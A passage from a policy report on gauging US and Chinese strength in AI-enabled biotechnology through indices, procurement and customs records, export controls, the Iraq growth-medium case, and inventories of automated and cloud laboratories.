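Harvard also gives the most weight to papers in vaccines and genetic engineering, where the United States led in ASPI's 2023 figures. Each of these fields has its own pillar, so its papers account for 7.5% of the score. Papers in each of the other five fields account for 2.5%, and China led in four of those fields in the same figures. Vaccine papers carry three times the weight of papers in synthetic biology, where China's lead is largest.

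The combined ranking also depends on the margins within each pillar. The four pillars in which the United States excels, according to the report, carry 40% of the weight, and China's two carry 45%. Suppose the United States leads by 12 points in each of its four, China leads by 10 in each of its two, and they tie in the rest. The United States then finishes 0.3 points ahead (4.8 to 4.5). Moving 5 percentage points of weight from vaccine research to pharmaceutical production would put China 0.8 points ahead (5.0 to 4.2). The real margins differ, but readers can try other weights with the sliders on Harvard's online dashboard.

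Harvard's index is also dated because it mainly uses data from 2023. The United States has since lost its lead in genetic engineering papers, which would probably narrow the gap. Using factory output or international patents instead of Harvard's patent count would widen it. Ordinary changes like these could plausibly alter the order, so Harvard's ranking is better evidence that the two countries were close in 2023 than that the United States was ahead.

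### The Special Competitive Studies Project's scorecard

SCSP's Tech Scorecard compares only the United States and China, and relies much more on expert judgement. It assesses each technology in five categories: innovation, industrial capacity, markets, talent and government support. Analysts choose the measures for each technology depending on its maturity. They might count start-ups for an emerging technology and use global market share for an established one.

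Analysts give each measure a high, medium or low weight and score the US and China from 1 (negligible) to 5 (dominant). They also judge which country the trend favours. The weighted scores determine which country leads each category, but SCSP publishes no overall number because that would require assumptions about how much each category matters. Instead, experts label the technology "US lead", "contested" or "China lead".

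This avoids the false precision of a total such as 78, but the experts still have to weigh the categories against each other. Readers cannot test those weights with a slider. The five-point scale also hides the size of a lead. Scores of 5 and 4 could mean that one country has 10% more patents than the other, or twice as many.

The scorecard lets analysts give less weight to poor or repetitive data and use a different source for each country when no single source covers both well. Using different sources can also introduce bias, since one may be more complete than the other. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese data may be missing or wrong and that its method is partly subjective. It tries to limit the subjectivity by asking several experts to judge individual measures.

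SCSP's 2025 assessment of synthetic biology shows how hard such judgements can be. It rated the United States as ahead and the trend as in its favour, both with low confidence, but the accompanying text described China as narrowing the gap.

Cure (2026), a New York healthcare innovation centre, combined a survey of 117 industry and academic leaders with paper counts and a study of trial infrastructure. It found the United States ahead in scientific quality and commercial depth, and China ahead in speed, scale and cost. A company choosing where to run a trial, or a government deciding what to fund, can use these separate findings without agreeing on how to weight them in a combined ranking.

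## Purchase records and trade data

Purchases come before results, so purchase records can give earlier warning than papers, patents or drug deals. Public buyers often have to advertise what they want to buy, customs offices record the goods that cross a border, and exporters need licences for some of those goods.

### How a procurement study works

The most detailed recent public studies of this kind cover AI for the Chinese military, not biology. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, analysed 2,857 notices in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) named the winners of AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. The three CSET researchers worked in six steps:

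1. They collected announcements of winning bids and of sole-source purchases, which involve no competition. A batch from January to April 2023 is missing.
2. They kept notices that contained at least one term from a long list of Chinese keywords, such as "machine learning", "robot" and "swarm".
3. They classified each remaining notice twice. One check looked for keywords in the title, and in the other GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, applied a written definition of "AI-related". If the two checks disagreed, a person decided.
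4. They used the same model to extract the project title, price, winner and other bidders, and checked a sample by hand.
5. They linked subsidiaries to parent companies, relying on what the companies' own websites disclosed.
6. They sorted the 338 organisations with at least two contracts into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership.

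Linking subsidiaries to their parent companies can change the results a lot. If a Velmark robot maker sells through three subsidiaries that win one contract each, a list of suppliers with two or more contracts will leave it out unless the subsidiaries are linked. In the CSET data, linking cut the number of organisations with at least two contracts from 439 to 338.

State-owned companies and research institutions with defence ties made up 11 of the top 15 suppliers. But nontraditional vendors made up almost three-quarters of the 338 organisations and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. The figures for nontraditional vendors probably overstate how far the PLA has moved beyond its usual suppliers, because they include companies with undisclosed state ties. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of these vendors almost certainly have such ties.

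The contracts were also small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. The number of notices rose 20%, from 1,039 in May–December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, though McFaul and colleagues report the increase as 16%. They conclude that the PLA bought significantly more AI, but it may also have published more of its contracts or used fashionable terms in more of their titles.

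Award notices name the winner but often give little detail about the product, so for *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied the PLA's requests for bids instead. They used the same method to find more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years, then reviewed a large subset by hand. Some requests are surprisingly specific about sensitive uses, probably because the PLA wants to attract companies that have never worked with it. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes a May 2025 request in which a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which are subject to US export controls.

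That request shows what the laboratory wanted, but not whether it got the chips. McFaul and Bresnick write that they cannot assess how widely the PLA uses American chips. Many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues reviewed had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably for trials. The documents do not show whether those trials produced anything that worked. One purchase can produce several documents, such as a notice of intent followed by a tender, and the PLA may not publish every award, so the totals of 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards do not mean that two-thirds of the projects failed.

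Both datasets exclude classified purchases. Outsiders also cannot easily check the work on requests, because the documents are no longer online and CSET does not cite them individually.

Neither study is much use for tracking biology. CSET excluded medical systems, and its title check treats words such as "bioinformatics", "metabolism", "disease" and even "equipment" as signs that a notice is not about AI. These exclusions make sense for a study of military AI, since army hospitals buy a lot of equipment. But if a search of the data found few biology projects, that would reflect the filter more than the PLA's actual purchases.

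### Why most flagged notices are false alarms

False alarms are an even bigger problem in searches of purchase records than in searches for papers on AI and biology, because relevant notices are usually rarer. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by Datenna, a company that sells data on China, describes a search of more than 850,000 PLA procurement records for the Chinese words for "smart" and "intelligence". The search flagged 1,617 records, or about one in 530.

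Suppose that a tracker is looking for automated biology laboratories and that 20 of 10,000 notices are relevant. Its filter catches 90% of the relevant notices and wrongly flags only 2% of the rest. That sounds accurate, but 2% of 9,980 is about 200, so only 18 of the 218 flagged notices are real. A second check with the same accuracy helps enormously if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first:

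| | All notices | Flagged once | Flagged by both checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Not relevant | 9,980 | 200 | 4 |
| Share that is relevant | 0.2% | 8% | 80% |

In practice, the two checks will often make the same mistakes. A keyword search and a language model could both wrongly flag a tender for an "intelligent laboratory" when the buyer only wants automatic lighting and door locks. If half of the 200 false alarms pass both checks, the final list has about 16 relevant notices and 100 irrelevant ones, so only 14% of it is relevant.

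Even the single filter is useful if people read what it flags. At 15 minutes per notice, reading the 218 flagged notices takes about 55 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for all 10,000. But the number of flagged notices is a misleading measure of activity, because it rises with the total number of notices. If the total grows to 12,000 the next year and the number of relevant notices stays at 20, the filter will flag about 258. A tracker that used this count would report an 18% increase in laboratory automation that had not happened.

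Finding out what the filter misses is also hard. Checking a random sample of rejects works well when relevant items are fairly common, as they may be among Epoch AI's rejected papers. Here, only two of the 9,782 rejected notices are relevant, so a sample of 1,000 has about an 80% chance of containing neither. A better test is to take purchases that laboratories have announced elsewhere, such as in press releases, and count how many the filter catches.

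### The nearest example in biology

Published procurement studies of AI-enabled biotechnology are hard to find and may not exist. The closest example concerns equipment for PCR, a standard method of copying and detecting genetic material. *China PCR Purchases Spiked in Months Before First Known Covid Cases* (Tarabay, 2021) describes a study by Internet 2.0, an Australian-American cybersecurity company. The company searched a website that gathers Chinese government notices and found 1,716 PCR contracts from 2007 to 2019.

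Spending in Hubei, the province that includes Wuhan, rose 84%, from 36.7 million yuan in 2018 to 67.4 million in 2019. The Independent reported that the number of contracts rose from 89 to 135. Internet 2.0 concluded with "high confidence" that the COVID-19 pandemic began much earlier than China had told the World Health Organization. Yet its two chief executives said the data did not support any conclusions about the origins of the disease.

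The company compared Hubei with other places and found that PCR spending was fairly flat in most of them. But it also rose sharply in Beijing, which suggests that such a jump can happen without a local outbreak of a new disease. The study gave no monthly figures outside Hubei, so readers cannot tell whether purchases elsewhere also rose late in the year, when many public bodies use up their budgets.

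There were ordinary reasons to buy PCR equipment in 2019. China had an epidemic of African swine fever, and laboratories were adopting PCR more widely anyway. Amesh Adalja, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said he did not know why purchases had risen in Hubei in particular, but did not think the data added anything to the debate.

Internet 2.0 singled out three purchases as "out of trend". One was by a district disease-control centre in Wuhan, which wanted detection equipment for the Military World Games that October. The games brought more than 9,000 athletes to the city, which seems enough to explain the purchase. With 135 contracts to choose from, anyone who already suspects an early outbreak will probably find three that seem to fit. A more convincing analysis would define suspicious purchases in advance, then check how often the same definition flags provinces and years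 that had no outbreak.

A study of AI-enabled biotechnology could avoid some of these problems by looking for combinations of purchases. Almost every biology laboratory has a PCR machine, so buying one reveals very little. An institute that buys liquid-handling robots, a server with AI chips and software to connect them within a year is more likely to be building an automated laboratory. Even then, the purchases may be unrelated, since at a large university the hospital may have bought the robots and the computer scientists the server.

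### From a request to skilled use

Each step between asking for a machine and using it well loses some of the machines. Suppose that Velmark's public laboratories publish requests for 100 robotic workstations:

| Stage | Workstations |
| --- | --- |
| Requested | 100 |
| Under contract | 80 |
| Delivered | 72 |
| Installed and working | 54 |
| Run by staff who can do complex experiments | 27 |

The count of 100 requests would overstate skilled use in these laboratories almost fourfold. But Velmark's companies do not have to advertise for bids. If they run another 90 workstations well, the country has 117 in skilled use, and the count is too low. The two errors nearly cancel out here, but they will not in every country. A country whose biotechnology is mostly private will look weaker in procurement records than one with the same machines in state institutes.

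Other purchases also go unrecorded. Security agencies can keep theirs secret, and small orders may fall below the value at which a public buyer must publish a notice. A company that sends its experiments to a cloud laboratory also does not need to buy a robot. A database of notices is therefore better for finding projects to investigate than for estimating how much equipment a country has.

### Customs codes and export licences

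Customs records include private buyers, which is their main advantage over procurement notices. Most countries classify traded goods with the Harmonized System, a set of six-digit codes to which each country can add its own digits. Governments designed the codes mainly for collecting tariffs and compiling trade statistics, and many are very broad. Mass spectrometers, which identify molecules by their mass, have had their own six-digit code since 2022, but it covers both the most advanced research instruments and those that test drinking water. Flow cytometers, which measure the properties of individual cells, generally share a code with many other optical instruments.

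Suppose Velmark's imports under such a code rise from $50 million to $56 million. The extra $6 million could represent 12 advanced cytometers at $500,000 each or 120 simple instruments at $50,000 each. If the records include quantities, analysts can calculate an average price, but a few expensive machines may barely change that average when there are hundreds of cheap ones. Goods that pass through a trading hub may also be recorded as exports to the hub, with no record of the final buyer. Customs data also exclude machines that buyers get from domestic manufacturers.

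Export controls can produce much more precise data. On January 16, 2025, the US Commerce Department introduced a new control code for two kinds of laboratory instrument. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025), it covers:

- flow cytometers and cell sorters that either have at least 26 detectors or channels or are specially designed for spectral analysis, which records a broad range of the light from each cell
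- certain mass spectrometers specially designed to study whole proteins, without first cutting them into pieces.

The bureau was concerned partly because these instruments produce large amounts of high-quality biological data, which countries of concern could use to train AI systems for military purposes, possibly including biological weapons. Exporters do not need a licence to ship to a group of close allies, and exceptions cover some other countries. The bureau reviews applications for China with a presumption of refusal. It expected the rule to add about 1,170 licences a year.

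The instruments had previously shared a control code with other goods. The bureau said the separate code would provide "more transparency in trade flows". It now requires an electronic filing for every shipment of these instruments to a long list of countries, including China. Officials can therefore see who wants to buy particular instruments, even when they refuse the sale. Outside analysts learn much less, because US law keeps individual licence applications confidential. The rule also exempts instruments that US regulators have cleared as medical devices, so the new data exclude many hospital purchases.

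An export control can also make export data misleading. Suppose Velmark bought 40 advanced cytometers a year from American companies before the United States restricted exports. Afterwards, it buys five from American companies, 15 from European ones and 25 from its own manufacturers. Recorded American exports to Velmark fall by almost 90%, although Velmark buys more cytometers than before.

Some evidence suggests this could happen with China. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025) cites two Chinese companies that advertise spectral cytometers with 64 and 38 channels, both well above the 26-channel limit. It adds that rivals make mass spectrometers in Singapore, the United Kingdom and the European Union, where the rule does not apply. The council represents more than 270 American companies that do business in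 China and wanted the government to suspend the rule, so it had a strong incentive to stress foreign competition. Channel counts are easy to check, but they do not show whether the Chinese machines are as accurate or reliable as American ones.

The controls still seem to be in force. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the American law firm Miller & Chevalier, lists them among the period's changes and mentions no repeal. Anyone using US export figures to track Chinese laboratories should therefore treat January 2025 as a break in the data and look for European, Singaporean and Chinese sales figures to fill the gap.

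### Iraq's missing growth medium

Purchase records can reveal a great deal when a country buys far more of a material than its declared activities need, as Iraq's biological weapons programme shows. In 1988, an Iraqi state import agency bought nearly 39,000 kg of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts of it to diagnose infections. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq told United Nations inspectors that it had never made biological weapons and had run only a ten-person military research programme.

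United Nations (1995), an April report by the inspectors to the Security Council, compared the purchase with Iraq's own figures for hospital use, which came to less than 200 kg a year. At that rate, the medium would have lasted at least 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five. Hospitals could have used at most 1,000 kg in that time, so Iraq had bought at least 39 times what they needed. Ordinary variation can explain the 84% rise in Hubei's spending on PCR equipment, but not an excess of this size.

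Iraq said the order had been a one-off mistake. In February 1995, chief inspector Rolf Ekeus told a closed meeting that Iraq had covered up a weapons programme, as Wright (1995) reported in the Los Angeles Times. In July, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents at a site called Al Hakam. *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005), by UNMOVIC, the UN body that later took over the inspections, says that Iraq made this admission under pressure from inspectors who had learned of the unexplained imports.

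The purchase had taken place seven years earlier. A record gives early warning only if somebody has access to it, and foreign suppliers and their governments held much of the information about Iraq's imports. In January 1999, the inspectors were still waiting for several governments to answer questions about Iraqi purchases (United Nations, 1999).

UNMOVIC estimates that the programme probably cost tens of millions of dollars, while the chemical and missile programmes each cost hundreds of millions. An analyst who looked only for unusually high spending could easily have missed it. The growth medium stood out because inspectors compared its quantity with a specific declared use.

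### What inspection added

The purchase figures alone could not rule out an absurd clerical error. The inspectors tested that explanation in several ways:

- They found about 22 tonnes of the medium still in storage, in drums of 25 to 100 kg. Hospitals normally receive packages of 1 kg or less, because the medium spoils quickly once opened.
- They asked for proof that the other 17 tonnes had gone to hospitals. Iraq produced documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.
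- They examined Iraq's claim that rioters had destroyed the hospitals' supplies in 1991. Iraq had not sent those hospitals any more medium, although it had plenty left.
- They found that the health ministry had kept buying small quantities through its own import office. It ordered a few kilograms of two media only months after the state agency had bought more than two tonnes of the same kinds.

The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* puts the missing amount at 20 tonnes instead of 17. The inspectors had evidence of further purchases in 1989 and 1990, which may explain the difference. Either figure is far more than Iraq's hospitals could have used.

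But inspectors had failed to expose the programme in the previous four years. UN teams first visited Al Hakam in September 1991 and noticed air defences, bunker-style buildings and a weak economic case for the animal feed it was supposed to make. However, their samples tested negative, and they assumed that nobody would produce dangerous bacteria in a plant with such poor containment. UNMOVIC later concluded that the inspectors had wrongly applied the standards of developed countries.

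The inspectors also visited a vaccine plant at Al Dawrah several times and judged it legitimate. Iraq had used the plant to make biological weapons agents, but had barely needed to change it. The inspectors could not have learned from the growth-medium figures which plant had used the medium. As with the Soviet programme, the missing information emerged only after a defection. Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen Iraq's weapons industry, fled to Jordan in August 1995, and Iraq then admitted the role of Al Dawrah and another civilian site.

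In their October report, the inspectors acknowledged that they would have to revise some of their own assessments (United Nations, 1995). In December, they maintained that Iraq's admission had confirmed what they had long believed (United Nations, 1995). Both statements can be true, since the inspectors had been right that the programme existed but wrong about some of the places involved.

For AI-enabled biotechnology, a similar comparison might be between a laboratory's purchases of chemicals and disposable plastic plates and the number of experiments it reports. A laboratory that uses ten times as many plates as its published work requires may be doing undisclosed work, but it may also be wasting plates or running experiments for paying customers. Somebody would have to visit to find out which.

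### Why the 2002 assessment was wrong

The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. In October 2002, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* stated that Iraq had biological weapons and was working on drones that could deliver them. It also called Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes a concern. Most US intelligence analysts thought the tubes were for enriching uranium.

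Iraq did try to buy the tubes, but investigators later concluded that it wanted them for ordinary artillery rockets, as some US government experts had suggested at the time. The quantities of growth medium, by contrast, were too large for any plausible civilian use.

The biological assessment depended less on purchases. Its most alarming claim, that Iraq had mobile production plants, came largely from a defector who had made it up. After the US-led invasion in 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for banned weapons and found no biological ones, but Iraq Survey Group (2004) reported activities that suggested Iraq hoped to resume its biological programme one day.

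In the 1990s, Iraq decided to make its own growth medium. Import records would not have shown this production, because foreign suppliers and customs offices would have had nothing to report. Even after the production was found, the Iraq Survey Group had no direct evidence that Iraq had used the medium to make weapons after 1991.

UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* argues that the inspections worked better than many governments believed. The inspectors' system for monitoring imports and exports tracked equipment with both civilian and military uses, and senior Iraqis said in interviews that inspections deterred them from restarting banned work. Iraq resumed banned missile development between 1999 and 2002, while the inspectors were away. UNMOVIC has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the absence of biological weapons in 2003 supports it.

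In 2003, inspectors could not verify what had happened to about 2,160 kg of Iraq's growth medium, according to the Project on Defense Alternatives. This was less than 6% of the 1988 purchase, but enough for more than ten years of hospital use. Such a gap could mean hidden weapons or poor bookkeeping. Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons, materials and documents, so even an honest official might have been unable to account for the difference.

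## Counting automated laboratories

Purchase records can show that an institute ordered a robot, but rarely whether anyone uses it. Lists of working laboratories should be a better measure of capability, because these laboratories have at least installed the machines. But the lists are short, and their compilers disagree about what to include.

### From one robot to a self-driving laboratory

The simplest common form of laboratory automation is a liquid-handling robot, which moves small measured volumes of liquid between plastic plates. A person loads the plates, starts the program and carries the plates to the next machine. Several machines connected by robotic arms and scheduling software can complete a whole procedure with little help.

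In a biofoundry, staff use automated equipment in a repeating cycle. They design a piece of DNA, build it, test it in cells and use the results to improve the next design. Cloud laboratories let remote customers use this kind of equipment. In a self-driving laboratory, AI uses the results of each round to choose the next experiments.

One laboratory can be a biofoundry, a cloud laboratory and a self-driving laboratory at once. Carnegie Mellon University notes that AI can make a cloud laboratory self-driving, and Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, found no generally accepted definition of either term. *Shenzhen Synthetic Biology Infrastructure* (2025), from SIAT, the research institute behind a large public facility in Shenzhen, describes the facility as a biofoundry in which design software sends instructions to modular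 groups of robots. EyeShenzhen (2023), a local news site, called it a "cloud laboratory" for users. SUAT, a Shenzhen university, says that AI drives the full cycle there, including redesign. Adding up separate lists of each type of laboratory could therefore count this facility three times.

### Levels of autonomy

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a scale with six levels, based on how much people intervene in the science. The first four are enough to rate most current laboratories:

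| Level | What the AI does |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Performs only the calculations or searches that people request |
| 1 | Carries out one limited scientific task, such as analysing data |
| 2 | Combines several scientific tasks in one workflow |
| 3 | Chooses and runs experiments, analyses the results and updates its model, within a question set by people |

Levels 4 and 5 are for systems with more freedom than this.

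Yu, Ang and colleagues (2025), in *Frontiers in biofoundry*, describe two facilities at different points on the scale. AutoBioTech, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, connects 14 devices that engineer strains of bacteria without human help. But it does not yet use machine learning to choose experiments, so it is at level 0. iBioFAB, a biofoundry at the University of Illinois, is at level 3. Researchers there supplied a starting protein sequence and a way to measure success. AI models then chose variants, robots built and tested them, and the models learned from the results. In four rounds over four weeks, the system made one enzyme about 16 times as active and another about 26 times as active, testing fewer than 500 variants of each.

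AutoBioTech is highly automated but is at level 0 because the levels depend only on who makes the scientific decisions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends reporting capability, scale and reliability separately. Ratings apply to individual projects rather than whole laboratories. If iBioFAB builds 1,000 DNA sequences that a customer has designed, that job is at level 0.

Ratings from different scales are not comparable. *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* (2022) puts self-driving laboratories at level 3 and above. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) puts a similar closed loop at level 4, and *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) reserves level 5 for self-driving laboratories. The top level in *Position* (2025) is level 3, which requires a laboratory that keeps improving itself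 across tasks. An analyst who merged ratings from these papers could easily rank laboratories in the wrong order.

A low autonomy rating can also reflect a deliberate choice. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* argues that full autonomy is too risky for large national facilities with many users, because failures are expensive and experiments vary so much.

### What the lists contain

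Lists of cloud laboratories are very short. A RAND overview published in April 2025 covers 15 worldwide. Brockmann and colleagues report that the first ones appeared in the United States and the United Kingdom, followed by China, Canada and Singapore. They count any laboratory that offers modular automated work as a service, but their examples include Automata, which advertises hardware, software and support for other organisations' automation teams and so seems closer to an equipment supplier. With only 15 entries, a few borderline cases like this could change how countries rank.

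The count also depends on when a laboratory is added to the list. Tom Ireland's *Cloud labs and remote research aren’t the future of science — they’re here* (2022) reported that Carnegie Mellon had asked the company Emerald to build it a cloud laboratory. The university still described the laboratory as "soon to open" at a workshop that seems to have taken place in October 2023. A list that includes announced projects would have counted it at least a year earlier than a list of working laboratories.

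The best-documented list of biofoundries is the membership of the Global Biofoundry Alliance. Hillson, Caddick and colleagues (2019), in *Building a global alliance of biofoundries*, name 16 founding members, one of them still pending. Yu and colleagues list 33 members as of August 2025:

| Country | Founding members, 2019 | Members, August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 3 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 4 |
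| Germany | 0 | 4 |
| Australia | 2 | 3 |
| Singapore | 1 | 2 |
| Canada | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 2 |
| China | 2 | 1 |
| Eight other countries | 2 | 8 |
| **Total** | **16** | **33** |

The halving of China's biofoundry count over six years is misleading, because the table leaves out what may be the country's most important public biofoundry. China's founding members, a Shenzhen institute and Tianjin University, are both missing from the 2025 list, and the only Chinese member now is a different institute, BioFoundry@TIB. The omitted biofoundry is the facility described above, which the Shenzhen institute's parent organisation opened at a cost of 722 million yuan (about $100 million), according to GMT8 Press' *Biomanufacturing ushers in a "super opportunity"*.

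The alliance accepts only non-commercial biofoundries and their supporters. Counting its members therefore misses much of the American total in particular, because Ginkgo Bioworks is a company. *Engineering biology and automation* names Ginkgo and the yeast producer Lesaffre as examples of firms with their own biofoundries. The count also misses some public facilities, since *New approaches to secondary metabolite discovery from anaerobic gut microbes* puts the number of publicly accessible biofoundries at about 40.

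The alliance counts the Agile BioFoundry, a consortium of seven US national laboratories, as one member, and does the same for the Paris Biofoundry, which has four sites. Counting sites instead would raise the American total from 7 to 13 and the French total from 1 to 4, but leave the British total at 4. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory belongs to the Agile consortium, so its new AMP2 laboratory might not change the American membership count.

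Members also differ greatly in how automated they are. One of Singapore's two, A\*STAR SPARROW, has a fully automated system for assembling, copying, screening and sequencing DNA. Germany's SynDNA Lab describes its work as semi-automated, and the Mexican member's entry in the list does not mention robots.

Few governments seem to publish a complete national list of automated laboratories, so analysts piece one together from facilities' websites and news reports. These sources can disagree about basic facts. EyeShenzhen described robotic arms at work in the Shenzhen facility in October 2023, but China Daily's *Tech foundation of future industries* says the facility started up in December 2024. Both may be right if the first report described a trial phase.

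Robot makers' sales figures would cover private laboratories too, but manufacturers rarely publish how many machines they sell in each country. Revenue is a poor substitute because it often combines sales of robots with sales of plates, software and repairs. Analysts have a similar problem with biomanufacturing. In July 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, called market data an imperfect proxy and asked for better commercial data.

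### Equal equipment, unequal output

A better measure than the number of laboratories is how much usable work they do:

successful experiments per week = experiments per running hour × running hours per week × (1 − failure rate)

Suppose Velmark and a neighbouring country each have one laboratory with identical robots. Each trained operator can keep the robots loaded and working for 30 hours a week.

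| | Velmark | Neighbour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiments per running hour | 20 | 20 |
| Trained operators | 1 | 4 |
| Running hours per week | 30 | 120 |
| Experiments per week | 600 | 2,400 |
| Failure rate | 30% | 10% |
| **Successful experiments per week** | **420** | **2,160** |

The neighbour gets more than five times as many successful experiments from the same equipment, so Velmark would produce slightly less even with five laboratories like its first. Buying a second set of robots without hiring anyone would double Velmark's count of laboratories but leave its output at 420, while hiring three operators instead would raise its output to 1,680 without changing the count.

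Facilities publish some throughput figures, but mostly for machines running at full speed. Hillson and colleagues report that the Edinburgh Genome Foundry can process over 2,000 DNA assembly reactions a week, 20 times as many as one person working by hand. They also report that biofoundries have few users and struggle to pay for staff and replacement equipment. A facility with these problems may run far below capacity.

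Some delays in automated laboratories have nothing to do with the robots. Yu and colleagues describe a system that built and tested 96 protein variants in each round. A round took about 59 hours, including less than an hour for the AI's work and 24 hours of waiting for a delivery of short DNA strands. Without the wait, the laboratory could have done about 70% more rounds in the same time.

Automated laboratories also need a lot of labour. In one biofoundry project from 2020, a team produced 17 chemicals in 85 days and spent an average of 360 staff hours on each. The total was about 6,100 hours, equivalent to roughly 13 people working full time for the 85 days.

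Analysts would learn more from a surprise test. DARPA, the US military's research agency, once gave a biofoundry 90 days to make 10 molecules it had never worked with, without saying in advance what they were or when the test would start. For six of the 10, the biofoundry made the molecule or a close relative. Such a test measures the staff, software and suppliers as well as the robots, though one test shows little about other facilities.

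Routine comparisons of laboratories need shared units. Ntumba's *Pioneering paper lays groundwork for smarter, connected biofoundries worldwide* describes a framework from five international biofoundries that separates projects, services, workflows and individual machine operations. The services range from access to a single instrument to support for the full design cycle. GCBA's *Research themes*, from an international project at the University of Illinois, sets out plans to develop common standards and metrics. If facilities adopted these, an inventory could record what each facility offers. It could also estimate output if it included running hours and failure rates.

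### AI systems that run laboratories

The most complex recent demonstration is AutoDNA, which a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* in November 2026. Sina's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026) reports that earlier autonomous systems mostly worked in areas with a single goal, a fixed procedure and simple instruments. AutoDNA coordinates more than 20 types of instrument.

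A researcher gives AutoDNA a task in ordinary language. AI agents then plan the experiment, write the protocol, control the equipment and adjust the process if necessary. According to InternetUA's *У Китаї створили лабораторію, якою керує штучний інтелект* (2026), people still restock reagents, replace consumables and maintain the machines. In one test, the system found a cancer-related mutation in a DNA sample. In another, it stored digital information in DNA and read it back correctly, which took 11,382 equipment operations. EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026) adds that its DNA synthesis yields were comparable to expert-optimised ones, and that it ran concurrent protocols 3.2 times as fast.

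The results are impressive, but the tests had known answers. A clinical test had already found the mutation, and the researchers knew what information they had given the system to store. On the scale above, these tests are stronger evidence of level 2 than of level 3, because AutoDNA combined many tasks but did not have to choose a series of experiments to answer an open question. iBioFAB's enzyme project reached a higher level on a much narrower task.

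The figure of 11,382 operations is better evidence of reliability than of output. If each operation had a 99.99% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of completing all of them without a failure would be

0.9999^11,382 ≈ 32%.

At 99.9%, it would be about 1 in 90,000. A system that completes such long procedures must therefore have extremely reliable machines or a good way to recover from errors, with or without human help. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) lists accumulated error among the main limits on physical autonomy and describes robust recovery as still immature. Developers could make their claims much easier to compare by reporting the number of human interventions per 1,000 operations.

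Other demonstrations automate smaller pieces of work. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a two-armed robot whose AI agents write protocols, turn them into robot instructions and detect mistakes. It grew cell cultures about as well as people did by hand. Chan and colleagues also report that scripts written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, successfully directed an ordinary liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA in three experiments. A laboratory with a cheap robot may therefore gain new abilities just by getting access to a better AI model, which an inventory of equipment would not record.

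Few laboratories have reached this stage. Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, a review based partly on interviews with 21 experts, found that laboratory robots were not widespread and that even advanced laboratories typically needed physical help from a human operator. The spring edition describes GPT-5's work with Ginkgo's cloud laboratory as autonomous, but experts told Teran that cloud laboratories could still automate only specific workflows, not the range of tasks a human researcher does. AutoDNA, which came out several months later, partly answers that criticism, but it is a single university system and does not show what commercial laboratories can do.

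### Where the users are

Remote access makes a laboratory's location a poor guide to who benefits from it. Brockmann and colleagues describe the usual steps. A customer creates an account with personal details, an affiliation and payment information, then plans the experiment in the provider's software. The customer may send samples or use the provider's materials. Robots run the experiment while the customer watches the data arrive, often in near-real time, and sometimes changes the instructions. The customer then downloads the results and may receive physical products.

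Suppose a cloud laboratory in Singapore completes 1,000 successful experiments a week, 400 of them for customers in Velmark. Those customers get almost as many experiments from it as from Velmark's own laboratory, which completes 420. An inventory would still count one laboratory in each country. Customs data may include samples that cross the border, but if the Singapore laboratory uses its own materials and sends back only results, there are no goods to record.

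The same thing happens within countries. EyeShenzhen quotes the manager of Cytorola, a small research company, as saying that the company relies on shared equipment worth millions of yuan. A survey of equipment owners would miss Cytorola.

Cloud laboratories' customer records could fill this gap. They could show how many organisations in each country use a laboratory, what kinds of experiments they order, how often these fail, whether customers return and how busy the machines are. Outsiders usually see only an address, a list of services and a few customers who agreed to publicity. Providers have commercial reasons to keep the rest private, but they could publish totals by country without naming customers, or share more detail with a government in confidence.

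Even complete records would not always identify the real user. Brockmann and colleagues warn that a secret state programme could work through a genuine university or research institute. The customer may also be software. DoNews' *华大智造发布AI驱动云端自主实验室SE-Fab-SynBio*, a machine-written news brief, reports that a subsidiary of the Chinese sequencing company MGI launched a cloud laboratory on November 6, 2026, where AI agents can order experiments directly and receive the data. The account would show who pays for the agent but perhaps not who gave it the task.

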